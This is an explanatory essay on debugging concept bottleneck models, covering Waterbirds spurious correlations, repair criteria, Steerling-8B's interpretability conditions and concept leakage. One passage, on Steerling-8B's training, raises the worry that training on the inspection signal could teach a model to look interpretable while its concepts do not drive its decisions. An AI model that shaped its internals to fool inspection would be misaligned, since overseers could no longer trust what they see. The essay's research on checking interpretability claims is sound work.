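# Debugging AI models through built-in concepts

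## How a model with named concepts works, and what counts as repairing it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first estimates a list of properties a person would recognise, such as whether the bird in a photograph has webbed feet, and then computes its answer from that list alone. An ordinary neural network has no such list. Training adjusts its millions of numerical weights until its answers are mostly right, but none of the weights has a name, and when an answer is wrong there is no obvious place to look. CBMs are appealing for debugging because someone who knows about birds can read the list, find the wrong item and change it, even if they don't know about neural networks.

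Researchers were building face and animal recognisers on human-defined attributes in 2009, before the idea had its current name. End-to-end networks, which go straight from pixels to answer, soon beat them on accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the design with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), and it has since grown into a small field. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on it, over four-fifths of them about images only.

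### Two stages and two losses

Write x for the input, c for the concepts and y for the answer. One part of the model, g, turns the input into a value for each concept. Another part, the label predictor f, turns those values into the answer. The whole prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x))

where the hat marks a prediction as opposed to the truth. In one of Koh and colleagues' two test cases, x is a knee X-ray, c is a set of ten features that radiologists grade (bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and so on), and y is the severity of osteoarthritis. In the other, x is a photograph of a bird, c is 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and y is one of 200 species. The label predictor is often just a weighted sum: multiply each concept value by a weight, add up the results, and pick the answer with the highest total. Since x can affect the answer only by way of the concept values,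 a person can overwrite one of them and recompute. A concept handle is a named value of this kind, one that a person can both read, to diagnose the model, and change, to alter its output.

Training means adjusting weights to shrink a loss, a number that measures how far predictions are from the truth. A CBM has two losses. The concept loss compares each predicted concept with its true value, and the label loss compares the final answer with the true answer. Koh and colleagues tried several ways of combining them. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values while g learns separately. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to whatever g puts out, errors included. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

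label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The developer's choice of λ matters a good deal for debugging. When λ is close to zero, training does almost nothing to make the concept values match their names, so the model is roughly an ordinary network with labels attached to one layer. Koh and colleagues saw this effect on the knee X-rays, where replacing the model's concept values with the correct ones at λ = 0.01 made its grades slightly worse.

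The bottleneck doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the joint model had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On birds, it got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. But the design assumes that the concepts capture everything the answer depends on. If they don't, either accuracy drops or the model encodes the missing information in its values for other concepts, a fault called concept leakage.

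### Where the concepts come from

Koh and colleagues used human labels. Radiologists had already graded the features in each knee X-ray. The bird labels were noisier, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows had a black-wing label, every crow got one. These bird labels describe the species, so a crow is labelled black-winged even if its wings are out of shot.

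Labelling concepts by hand is slow, and much recent work gets them from other models. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an early large language model, to list the features that matter for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They removed duplicates and near-synonyms of the class name, then used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, to score every training image against every concept. They added a new layer to an existing network and trained each unit in it to track the CLIP scores for one concept. After discarding the units that tracked their concept poorly, they trained a weighted sum of the remaining units to predict the class, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, the model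 used 4,505 concepts and reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the ordinary network.

Nobody labels the concepts by hand in this method or confirms the labels, so "webbed feet" means whatever CLIP's scores for those words happen to track. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead uses an object detector and records a 1 if the detector finds the concept in the image and a 0 if it does not. These labels are more clear-cut, but they are still machine-generated.

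A third source of concepts is the training images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a bird classifier whose concepts are small patches of training photographs, ten for each species. The network compares every region of a new image with every stored patch, keeps the highest similarity score for each patch, and combines these scores in a weighted sum. Given a picture of a clay-colored sparrow, the network gave a similarity score of 3.954 to a patch showing that species' head and 1.447 to one showing the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Each detector exists before it has a name, so a person has to look at the patch and work out whether it stands for the stripe on the head, the colour, or the reeds behind the bird.

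Knab and colleagues class these patch networks as relatives of CBMs. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, count them as CBMs because each concept comes with an explanation that a person can understand. The broader definition seems more convenient for debugging, since the same edits apply to both kinds of model.

All these models are interpretable by design, meaning that the explanation is part of the computation that yields the answer. Post-hoc interpretability instead tries to explain an ordinary model after it has been trained, for instance by highlighting influential pixels or by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept off the network's internal values. Koh and colleagues found that probes on a standard bird network got about 9% of concepts wrong, against 3% for the CBM. The larger difference is that even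 a probe that reads "bone spur" perfectly doesn't show how to change what the network computes about bone spurs and nothing else, so it is hard to test whether the concept affected the answer at all. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that researchers should abandon post-hoc explanation and build interpretable models instead, a position that Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. The probe results don't support going that far, because several later techniques do edit the internal values of finished networks. The two approaches can also overlap. Oikarinen and colleagues begin with a finished network, but the new model is still interpretable by design because its answers all run through the concept layer.

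### A waterbird on land

Many faults in image classifiers come from a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study one. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and they made the images by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

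A network can do very well on such data by relying mainly on the background. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network had an average accuracy of 97.3% on test images, but when they split the images into four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background, its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. Measuring this worst-group accuracy is the usual way to detect reliance on a spurious correlation, but it works only if somebody has already guessed which attribute to split the images by.

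An invented CBM with two concepts makes the fault easy to follow. Each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the label predictor computes

score = 2 × webbed feet + 3 × sea background − 2.5

A positive score means "waterbird". Suppose the model identifies both concepts correctly in every picture, and all waterbirds and no landbirds have webbed feet. The model correctly classifies a waterbird at sea, which scores 2.5, but misclassifies a waterbird on land, which scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.

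A user who notices the error could set "sea background" to 1. The score would rise to 2.5 and the answer would be right, but the concept value would be false because there is no sea in the picture. The next waterbird on land would score −0.5 again. No truthful change to the concept values would help, because both were already correct and the fault is in the weights.

Deleting the sea concept from the label predictor leaves the bird's score at 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. It also lowers the score of every waterbird at sea to −0.5, because the constant of −2.5 was set when the sea concept still added to the score. So the repair must include refitting the constant, for example to −1.

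| Bird and background | Original model | "Sea" deleted | "Sea" deleted, constant refitted to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, sea | 2.5 (right) | −0.5 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| Waterbird, land | −0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| Landbird, sea | 0.5 (wrong) | −2.5 (right) | −1 (right) |
| Landbird, land | −2.5 (right) | −2.5 (right) | −1 (right) |

On data with the same proportions of birds and backgrounds as the Waterbirds training set, the original model would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Deletion alone leaves a model that classifies every image as a landbird. Since waterbirds make up a little under a quarter of that set, average accuracy would fall to about 77%, and worst-group accuracy would still be zero.

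Real models are more complicated than the toy model. Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why deleting a concept may not be enough. The model may have relied on the concept so heavily that it performs badly without it, as happens with the toy model. Or the remaining concepts may carry some of the deleted concept's information, as they would if the "webbed feet" value also rose slightly whenever the picture contained water. In that case, refitting a constant would not be enough either, and the part of the model that detects concepts would also need retraining.

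An automatic recipe for generating concepts can give a bird classifier a "sea background" concept. One of Oikarinen and colleagues' prompts asks for the things most commonly seen around a class, and the sea is a valid answer for a puffin, though they left that prompt out when they built their own bird model. Enouen and Galhotra see an advantage in including such concepts, because a person can find and remove a shortcut that has its own entry in the list.

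### What counts as a repair

Debugging means noticing that a model goes wrong, locating the cause, correcting it and checking that the correction worked. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) organises the repair of ordinary image networks into a similar cycle, repeated when a model has several faults. In the bird example, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy reveals the fault. Locating the cause means determining whether the model misread a concept or combined correct concepts badly, which is possible with a CBM's structure but not an ordinary network's. Correction can mean changing one answer or changing the model, and the two are easy to confuse because correcting the answer for a single picture looks like a success.

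Claims about debugging most often go beyond the evidence when they concern whether a repair worked. Here, "demonstrated repair" means a correction that meets four conditions: the fault is gone on new cases, the edit does little other damage, editing the named concept worked better than editing a random one, and a simpler method would not have done as well.

Researchers who edit facts inside language models already test for something close to the first half of this. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) requires an edit to produce the new answer to the target question, carry over to rewordings of that question, and leave unrelated answers unchanged. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists the same three tests. Setting "sea" to 1 for a single photograph corrects the answer for that photograph and leaves every other answer unchanged, but the correction does not carry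 over, so the model still misclassifies the next waterbird on land.

The two main measures of an edit that applies to many cases are its correction rate, the share of wrong answers it fixes, and its disruption rate, the share of right answers it spoils. Neither means much alone. For example, a medical model edited to answer "emergency" to every message would correct all its missed emergencies, but it would also spoil every right answer it had given on non-emergencies.

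Both numbers measure the model's answers because explanations can mislead at this stage. Pahde and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions after adding a piece of text to some images of one class. When the text was added to every test image, one network's accuracy was 30.2%. A correction method raised it to 79.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 3.5 points. The share of the explanation map that fell on the text barely changed, from 63.9% to 65.6%, so anyone judging the repair by the map would have concluded that it had failed.

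The comparison with a random concept guards against crediting the chosen concept with improvements that any edit might produce. Changing any internal value enough will alter some answers, and a few of those changes will be improvements. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) edited hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B, a language model with built-in concepts. The edits corrected 20% of the medical emergencies the model had missed, which might have looked like a modest success without the comparison, but also made it miss 53% of those it had correctly detected. The researchers could not distinguish this result from the effect of editing random concepts.

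Similar controls have also cast doubt on post-hoc methods. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested second networks that researchers train to break a finished model's internal values into many separate features. Sparse autoencoders with parts fixed at random values scored 0.73 on a test of editing the model through its features, and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

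The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Sam Marks, in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, argues that interpretability methods should beat other methods "in a fair fight" on a task whose goal has nothing to do with interpretability. For example, a technique that uses honesty-related data to make a model more honest should be compared with alternatives such as telling the model to be honest and training it further on the same data. In an example from his own work, he and his collaborators built a classifier to infer people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender. They did this by finding the units in a language model that seemed to respond to gender and switching them off. He later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and then training a classifier worked about as well. Orgad and colleagues set the same standard,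 and cite a benchmark on which plain prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

A network without named concepts can already do well on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues trained one to minimise its error on the worst group instead of its average error, and stopped the training early. This raised worst-group accuracy from the standard network's 60.0% to 86.0%, but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.2%. The method needed a background label on every training image, so someone had to know about the fault before training. If a CBM reached a similar worst-group accuracy without those labels, because a person saw "sea background" in its list of concepts and removed it, that would be good evidence that named concepts are useful.

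## Why named concepts should make faults easier to find and fix

Builders of models with named concepts have promised easier debugging, not just a better score on Waterbirds. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) showed how to turn a trained network into a CBM, and wrote that users could then "quickly debug and update the model" without retraining it or collecting new data. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built a model that treats a protein as a text whose letters are amino acids. They gave it 718 concepts, such as electric charge, and called it "debuggable" by design.

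Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, makes the boldest claims. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay revised in March 2026, its chief executive, Adebayo (2024), calls the model "fully transparent by design". Adebayo claims that when the model misbehaves, a user can suppress the responsible concepts instead of retraining it. He reports that this cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than further training on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. The first version of the company's technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes the whole procedure as a loop of splitting an output into concept contributions, looking up similar training data, editing the relevant concept and verifying the change.

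There are at least five separate arguments behind these promises. It helps to take them apart, because each one needs a different assumption.

### Five arguments and what they assume

The simplest argument is that a developer has less to search. An ordinary network has millions of weights, whereas Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 concepts and one of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' skin-lesion classifiers has eight. That classifier scored 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

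But lists of concepts can get long. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the rule of thumb that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. Steerling-8B has about 33,000 named concepts, and up to 160 concepts, most of them unnamed, can contribute to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Ranking them by contribution makes the list manageable if a few large contributions cause the error, but won't help much if a hundred small ones do.

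Ismail and colleagues list four questions that a debugger could answer with their protein model: whether it learned an important feature, whether it relies on a spurious one, when it is likely to fail, and how to correct an unwanted correlation. They then planted a fault by training a small version of the model with one concept, aromaticity, scaled so badly that the model could hardly learn it. The weights linking aromaticity to the amino acids were essentially zero, so they predicted that changing the concept would not affect the proteins the model generated, and an intervention confirmed this.

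This is a neat demonstration, but of an easy case. The researchers knew which of the 718 concepts to look at, and they diagnosed the fault without fixing it. A row of zeros is also about the most conspicuous fault a weighted sum can have. The weight on a spurious concept looks much like any other weight, so spotting it takes someone who knows the subject.

A short list of concepts is only useful if they affect the answer, as they do in a CBM. Concepts that a probe finds may not. Ismail and colleagues compared their model with protein models that receive the same properties as extra input tags, which can have little influence after training. They changed 14 properties one at a time and measured the resulting proteins. Their model moved the properties in the intended direction about three times as far as the tagged models did. The argument that a CBM's concepts affect the answer assumes that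 the model has no other route to it, but their model also has an unnamed part alongside the concepts. They acknowledge that relying on this part could cause the model to ignore the concepts.

Another argument is that people diagnose and repair the same object. Rudin points out that with a black box and a separate explanation of it, "we must troubleshoot two models rather than one". In the toy bird classifier, a person deletes the same weight that reveals the reliance on sea backgrounds. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the August version of the Guide Labs paper, makes a similar point about steering. To steer an ordinary language model towards a concept, researchers first have to estimate which pattern of internal values represents it. In Steerling-8B that pattern is one of the model's own parameters.

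This assumes that the concept causes the error and is not just a symptom of it. Suppose a medical model misreads the units in a message, so its "medical risk" value comes out too low and it misses an overdose. Raising the value might correct that answer, but the model would still misread the units in the next message.

Naming the concepts also lets people who know the subject correct the model. In the protein model, the weights from electric charge are negative for the two acidic amino acids and positive for two basic ones. Histidine counts more towards positive charge at pH 6 than at pH 7, which matches its chemistry. A biochemist could check these results without knowing how the network works. Yuksekgonul and colleagues similarly suggest that a domain expert who sees something counter-intuitive in the weights can edit them.

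Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated. I think this is good evidence for readable models but weaker evidence for CBMs, because the grid project's features came from records such as cable accounts and inspections. A CBM predicts its concept values, so the expert also needs the concept names to be accurate. People also have to use the explanations well, which isn't guaranteed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites extensive experiments on this with "sometimes nonintuitive results".

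The last argument is that named concepts make it easier to compare a model with its retrained versions. Two networks with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so an explanation recovered from one may not fit the other. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026), a position paper calling for explicit concepts in language models, cites comparisons in which only a fraction of sparse autoencoder features reappeared after retraining with a different random seed. Madsen and colleagues reply that a fixed concept library avoids this problem because the list of concepts stays the same between runs, even though the parameters vary. A developer could then look up "medical risk" in each new version and compare.

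But a fixed list of names doesn't guarantee fixed meanings. The variable called "medical risk" could respond to different text in the two versions, or have a different weight, so an edit that repaired one version might damage the other. Shani notes that researchers have run these stability tests mainly on post-hoc methods, and calls extending them to concept bottlenecks an open problem. Until somebody does that, I think this is the least supported of the five arguments.

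### Guide Labs' five conditions

Madsen and colleagues turn several of these assumptions into conditions developers can check. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) has a similar aim, deriving architectures from stated premises about interpretability.

For each token it could write, a language model computes a score called a logit. The agreement condition compares two numbers: Δℓ, the change in a logit that someone observes after an edit, and Δ̂ℓ, the change that the concept contributions predicted beforehand. It requires

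|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the largest error the developer will tolerate. Suppose "medical risk" contributes 1.5 to the logit for "urgent". The predicted effect of deleting the concept is a fall of 1.5. If the logit actually falls by 1.4, the account passes with a tolerance of 0.2 and fails with a tolerance of 0.05.

| Condition | What it requires | Does the design guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept variables are part of the computation that produces the output | Yes |
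| Agreement | The contributions predict the effect of an edit to within ξ | Yes, with no error, for edits to the final sum |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for edits of this kind | No, it depends on the training |
| Interpretation | Each description matches what its variable encodes | No, someone has to check |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest | No, someone has to measure it |

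The guarantee of agreement holds only when someone changes a concept value in the final sum and leaves everything else alone. To steer Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's pattern to the internal values at several earlier layers. The layers between these edits and the final sum transform what they receive, so adding up contributions no longer gives an exact prediction. Once the edit has changed one token, the context for later tokens changes too.

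Validity was a problem. Near the end of the main training run, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model towards a random sample of 72 concepts. Roughly a third never became active, however strongly they steered, a failure they link to rarer concepts. They attributed the problem to the model never having encountered this kind of edit in training, and added short training phases to teach it to respond. So even when every concept is on the path to a model's output, the model may not respond when someone tries to steer it towards one.

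The researchers first checked the concept names, which a language model had written. They showed people the words most typical of the text labelled with each concept. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

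This is decent evidence that the names describe the labelled text, but it is little evidence about the variables inside Steerling-8B, because the typical words came from the text and not from the model. In a separate, more direct test of the model, another language model compared the names of a sample of concepts with the tokens whose logits each concept raises most, and rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average. Even this test can't rule out concept leakage, since a variable could raise tokens that fit its name and also carry other information.

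The coverage figure is 0.876, so concepts supply nearly 88% of the total size of the contributions to a logit, averaged over predictions, and the residual supplies the rest. These concepts include the named ones and about 100,000 unnamed ones that the model developed during training. If named concepts contributed 2 to a logit, unnamed concepts 5 and the residual 1, coverage would be 7/8, or 0.875, but only a quarter of the total would come from concepts that had a name before training. That quarter is the more relevant figure for someone hoping to find a fault by reading a list of names.

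### Objections and replies

Even if all five conditions hold, an exact account of how much a concept contributed doesn't explain why the concept was active. The part of a CBM that estimates the concepts is usually an ordinary neural network, and in Steerling-8B the concept module has only about 4% of the parameters. If "medical risk" is near zero for a message about chest pain, the contributions show that the concept added almost nothing, but the reason lies somewhere in the other 96% of the parameters.

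The makers do offer ways to trace results back to the input. Ismail and colleagues estimate which amino acids push a concept value up or down, and Madsen and colleagues estimate which parts of a prompt influenced the output. Both can narrow the search, but Rudin's objection to highlighting influential pixels also applies to them. Knowing which parts of an input influenced a network doesn't tell anyone how the network used them. In Rudin's example, the pixels highlighted as evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky look essentially the same as those highlighted as evidence that it shows a flute.

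Guide Labs also retrieves training text that resembles an output. Adebayo describes this as tracing which documents "drove" the output, but the technical paper claims only that the method finds similar text, and states, "we do not claim training influence". Deleting the retrieved documents and retraining the model might therefore not change the output.

Madsen and colleagues answer the broader objection by limiting their claim. They define inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, such as how much a concept contributed, and "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". I think this is a reasonable position, though it falls far short of "fully transparent by design". If a developer knows that the model misidentified a concept, rather than combining correct concepts badly, they know which part to retrain.

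Another objection is that the fault may involve a concept that isn't on the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that CBMs traditionally need a complete set of concepts in advance, and suggests that models with structural constraints such as sparsity may be better for discovering features nobody specified. This matters because much of debugging is finding features that the model wrongly relies on and the developer didn't anticipate.

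When a model's list of concepts is incomplete, developers usually add a part that doesn't use named concepts. This restores accuracy, but faults in that part are harder to find. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 concepts to build a classifier for CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. It reached 52.0% accuracy, while the original network reached 70.1%. Adding a residual that reads the network's internal values directly raised accuracy to 68.0%, recovering 16 of the 18 missing percentage points.

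They reply that their residual mostly changes the prediction when the concepts give the wrong answer, and that a user can switch it off to see how the concepts do alone. They concede that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Ismail and colleagues think a model that generates sequences can't avoid having an unnamed part, because no fixed list of concepts could include everything the task needs. Removing the residual from Steerling-8B would have automatically raised coverage to 1, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the loss of capability was too large.

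I think the best reply is that people can at least use a measured residual to decide when to stop searching the list. If the residual supplied most of a wrong answer, editing named concepts is probably the wrong approach. Adebayo adds that people can inspect the unnamed concepts after training, and reports finding one for British spelling and another for broken Unicode. Such inspection could well reveal faults nobody anticipated, but it requires people to work out what a variable represents after training, which built-in names were supposed to make unnecessary.

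The most serious objection is to Steerling-8B's training, which includes a loss that rewards concept values for matching their labels. In the LessWrong post *Steerling-8B*, a sceptical reader of the company's announcement called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model would learn to look interpretable while the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

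The objection is too strong if taken literally. Each concept's contribution is a term in the sum that produces the logit, so changing that term while holding the others fixed changes the logit. Changing a post-hoc explanation trained to please its readers would not change the output.

The design doesn't answer two weaker versions. One is that the concepts might contribute very little. The residual is what remains of the model's internal state after subtracting the concept contributions, so the parts always add up, even if the concepts are nearly irrelevant. Madsen and colleagues describe such an account as exact but "practically vacuous". They randomly drop the residual during training to discourage the model from relying on it, and the coverage figure suggests that this has worked reasonably well for named and unnamed concepts together.

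Because of concept leakage, a concept might also have a real effect that doesn't match its name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. The account of its contribution would be numerically correct, but the name would be misleading. To discourage this, they sometimes fed the output layer the correct labels instead of the model's own estimates, so that training to predict text wouldn't distort those estimates. They did so all the time at the start of training and half the time later on. Because a model in use has no correct labels, they had stopped entirely by the end of the next stage, which leaves the protection weakest in the finished model.

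Shani points out that researchers still lack criteria for telling whether a model really encodes an explicit concept or has only learned a feature that correlates with the training objective. For debugging, comparison with random concepts is a practical test, and the hazard concepts that Basu and colleagues edited in Steerling-8B failed it.

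## Checking that a concept means what its name says

Concept names need to be checked before anyone diagnoses the model, because every later step of debugging relies on them. If the variable called "webbed feet" responds to water instead, someone diagnosing the model will blame the wrong part and repair something that wasn't broken. Comparing each concept's value with the truth is not enough, because a concept can match the truth and still mislead.

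### How an accurate concept can mislead

Suppose a CBM must tell seabirds from land birds, and one of its concepts is "has wings". Every bird in the data has wings, so the true value is always 1. The model's value is 0.9 for seabirds and 0.8 for land birds, perhaps because photographers catch more seabirds in flight. Both values round to 1, so the concept is 100% accurate by the usual measure. But the label predictor has learned to output "seabird" when the value is above 0.85 and "land bird" when it is below.

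Someone looks at a picture of a robin, notices the value of 0.8, and sets it to 1.0 because the robin obviously has wings. Although this correction is true, it changes the model's answer from "land bird", which was right, to "seabird". The same correction does no harm on a seabird, so anyone who tried it only on seabirds would conclude that the concept works.

Through concept leakage, the decimals of the "has wings" score carry information about the answer that has nothing to do with whether the bird has wings.

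Joint training is the most direct cause, because it adjusts the concept values to improve the final answer as well as to match the concept labels. A gap between 0.8 and 0.9 adds little to the concept loss and can greatly reduce the label loss. Sequential training doesn't adjust the concept values to improve the final answer, but if the gap exists for some other reason, the label predictor will still learn to use it. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true values, where "has wings" is 1 for every bird, so there is no threshold at 0.85 to learn.

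Leakage also requires concept values that can carry extra information, as soft values (probabilities or other continuous scores) can. Rounding the values before they reach the label predictor would turn both 0.8 and 0.9 into 1 and erase the difference. A rounded concept can still leak, but only by being wrong for some inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would catch.

Leakage is more useful to the model when there are too few concepts, because the listed concepts alone may not separate two species. Correlated concepts also make the names less reliable. If nearly every black-winged bird in the training data also has a black tail, the model can use the tail to predict both concepts with almost no loss of accuracy.

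Researchers noticed the problem within a year of Koh and colleagues' paper. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that learned concept values carry information beyond the concepts they stand for, and that the natural remedies don't fully work. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) used post-hoc methods to trace concepts back to the input, and concluded that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful there. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) described a trade-off that makes the problem persist. Training the label predictor on predicted concept probabilities instead of true concept values gives better answers, but it corrupts the concept predictions and makes them harder to correct by hand.

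### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two leakage scores. Both rest on mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write C for the true value of a concept, Ĉ for the model's value and y for the answer. The concept leaks information about the answer when

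I(Ĉ; y) > I(C; y)

The concepts-task leakage score averages this excess over all concepts. The interconcept leakage score applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts, subtracting the information their true values share from the information their predicted values share and averaging over all pairs.

Suppose half the birds in the example are seabirds. The true value of "has wings" never varies, so it carries zero bits of information about the answer. The predicted value determines the answer, so it carries one bit, all of which is leakage. Suppose the model also correctly predicts "webbed feet", which only the seabirds have. The predicted values of the two concepts then share one bit, while their true values share none because "has wings" is constant. The same fault therefore raises both scores.

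Parisini and colleagues found that the scores strongly predict how models behave when people correct their concepts, and do so better than existing measures. Developers can therefore get a warning before anyone corrects a concept. The researchers also examined concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept with a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single value. CEMs are designed to let some information about the answer into these vectors, but the researchers found that information also leaked between concepts.

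*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares the scores of four designs, with one training run of each:

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM has the best leakage score, near zero, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Editing those concepts may therefore have little effect on the answer. A low leakage score is reassuring only if someone has also checked that the answer depends on the concepts.

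The scores are also estimates, because nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for continuous values from a limited set of images. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a related measure, mostly on synthetic data. They found that its stability depended on the classifier they used to estimate the information, and that XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable. Small differences between two models' scores are probably weak evidence of a real difference.

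Parisini and colleagues finish with practical guidelines for reducing leakage. The causes of leakage suggest a designer's main options, which are to train the label predictor on true concept values, round the predicted ones, give the concept loss a large weight, and add the missing concepts. Each has a drawback, which for the first two can be severe when the concept list is short.

### Is some leakage worth keeping?

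*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that preventing leakage usually reduces accuracy too much. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate. On the bird task, an independently trained CBM with only 22 concepts identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a hybrid model with the same concepts and 500 extra unnamed values identified 73.3%.

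The proposal is to allow leakage but control where it goes. Leakage is "benign" if the extra values hold the information that the concepts lack, while the information belonging to each concept stays in the part that a person overwrites. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

average label loss when every named concept has its true value

In the wings example, this term would set "has wings" to 1 for every bird during part of the training. Every bird would then be above the 0.85 threshold and classified as a "seabird", so the model would have to use something else to tell seabirds from other birds.

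The hybrid model's concepts were almost as accurate as the independent model's (93.7 against 93.9, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing), and correcting them improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models with different random seeds. Without the extra term, the overlap was only 2.0.

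So leakage doesn't have to spoil the named concepts, but in the hybrid model the leaked information sits in what is effectively a residual. That's better than hiding it inside "has wings", because nobody will mistake an unnamed value for a statement about wings. The information is still no easier to inspect, though, and the model could easily be relying on sea backgrounds through its 500 unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that spurious correlations are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks, even though they are often the whole problem for someone debugging a model.

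Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems only partly right, because the model's concepts account for everything the label predictor used, which is what a debugger needs, even if they don't capture everything about the bird. The stronger, practical argument is that few people will want to debug a model that is wrong more than half the time.

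### Concepts that respond to the wrong part of the image

A model may predict a concept accurately by looking at a part of the image that doesn't contain it. Koh and colleagues give every bird of a species the same labels, so a crow is labelled "black wing" even when its wings are out of shot. A network can then match the label only by looking at some other part of the bird. Such a network lacks what researchers call locality, which means that the prediction of a concept depends on the region that contains it.

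In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite several earlier studies that found poor locality in CBMs, and built a model to improve it. For each concept, SL-CBM maps how strongly each region of the image suggests that concept, then uses the maps in estimating the concept values. They tested it on RIVAL-10, a set of photographs in ten everyday classes on which people have outlined 18 visual attributes. One of their measures is the share of the highlighted area that falls inside the outline, scaled down slightly for classification errors. SL-CBM scored 44.6%, compared with 39.3% for an earlier model based on CLIP, and 21.6% and 13.9% for two post-hoc CBMs of the kind Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced.

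This is progress, but more than half of what SL-CBM highlighted was still outside the outline. SL-CBM scored 16.2% on a more standard measure that also penalises a map for missing part of the outlined region, slightly below the CLIP-based model's 17.1%. Zhang and colleagues produced the other models' maps with a separate post-hoc method, so some of the difference in scores may come from the maps rather than the models themselves.

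The same experiment shows how little a model's final answers can reveal about its concepts. One of the post-hoc CBMs classified 90% of the images correctly. For each image, the researchers then took as many of its highest-scoring concepts as there were concepts truly present, and only 40% of those it picked were right.

### Concepts labelled by other models

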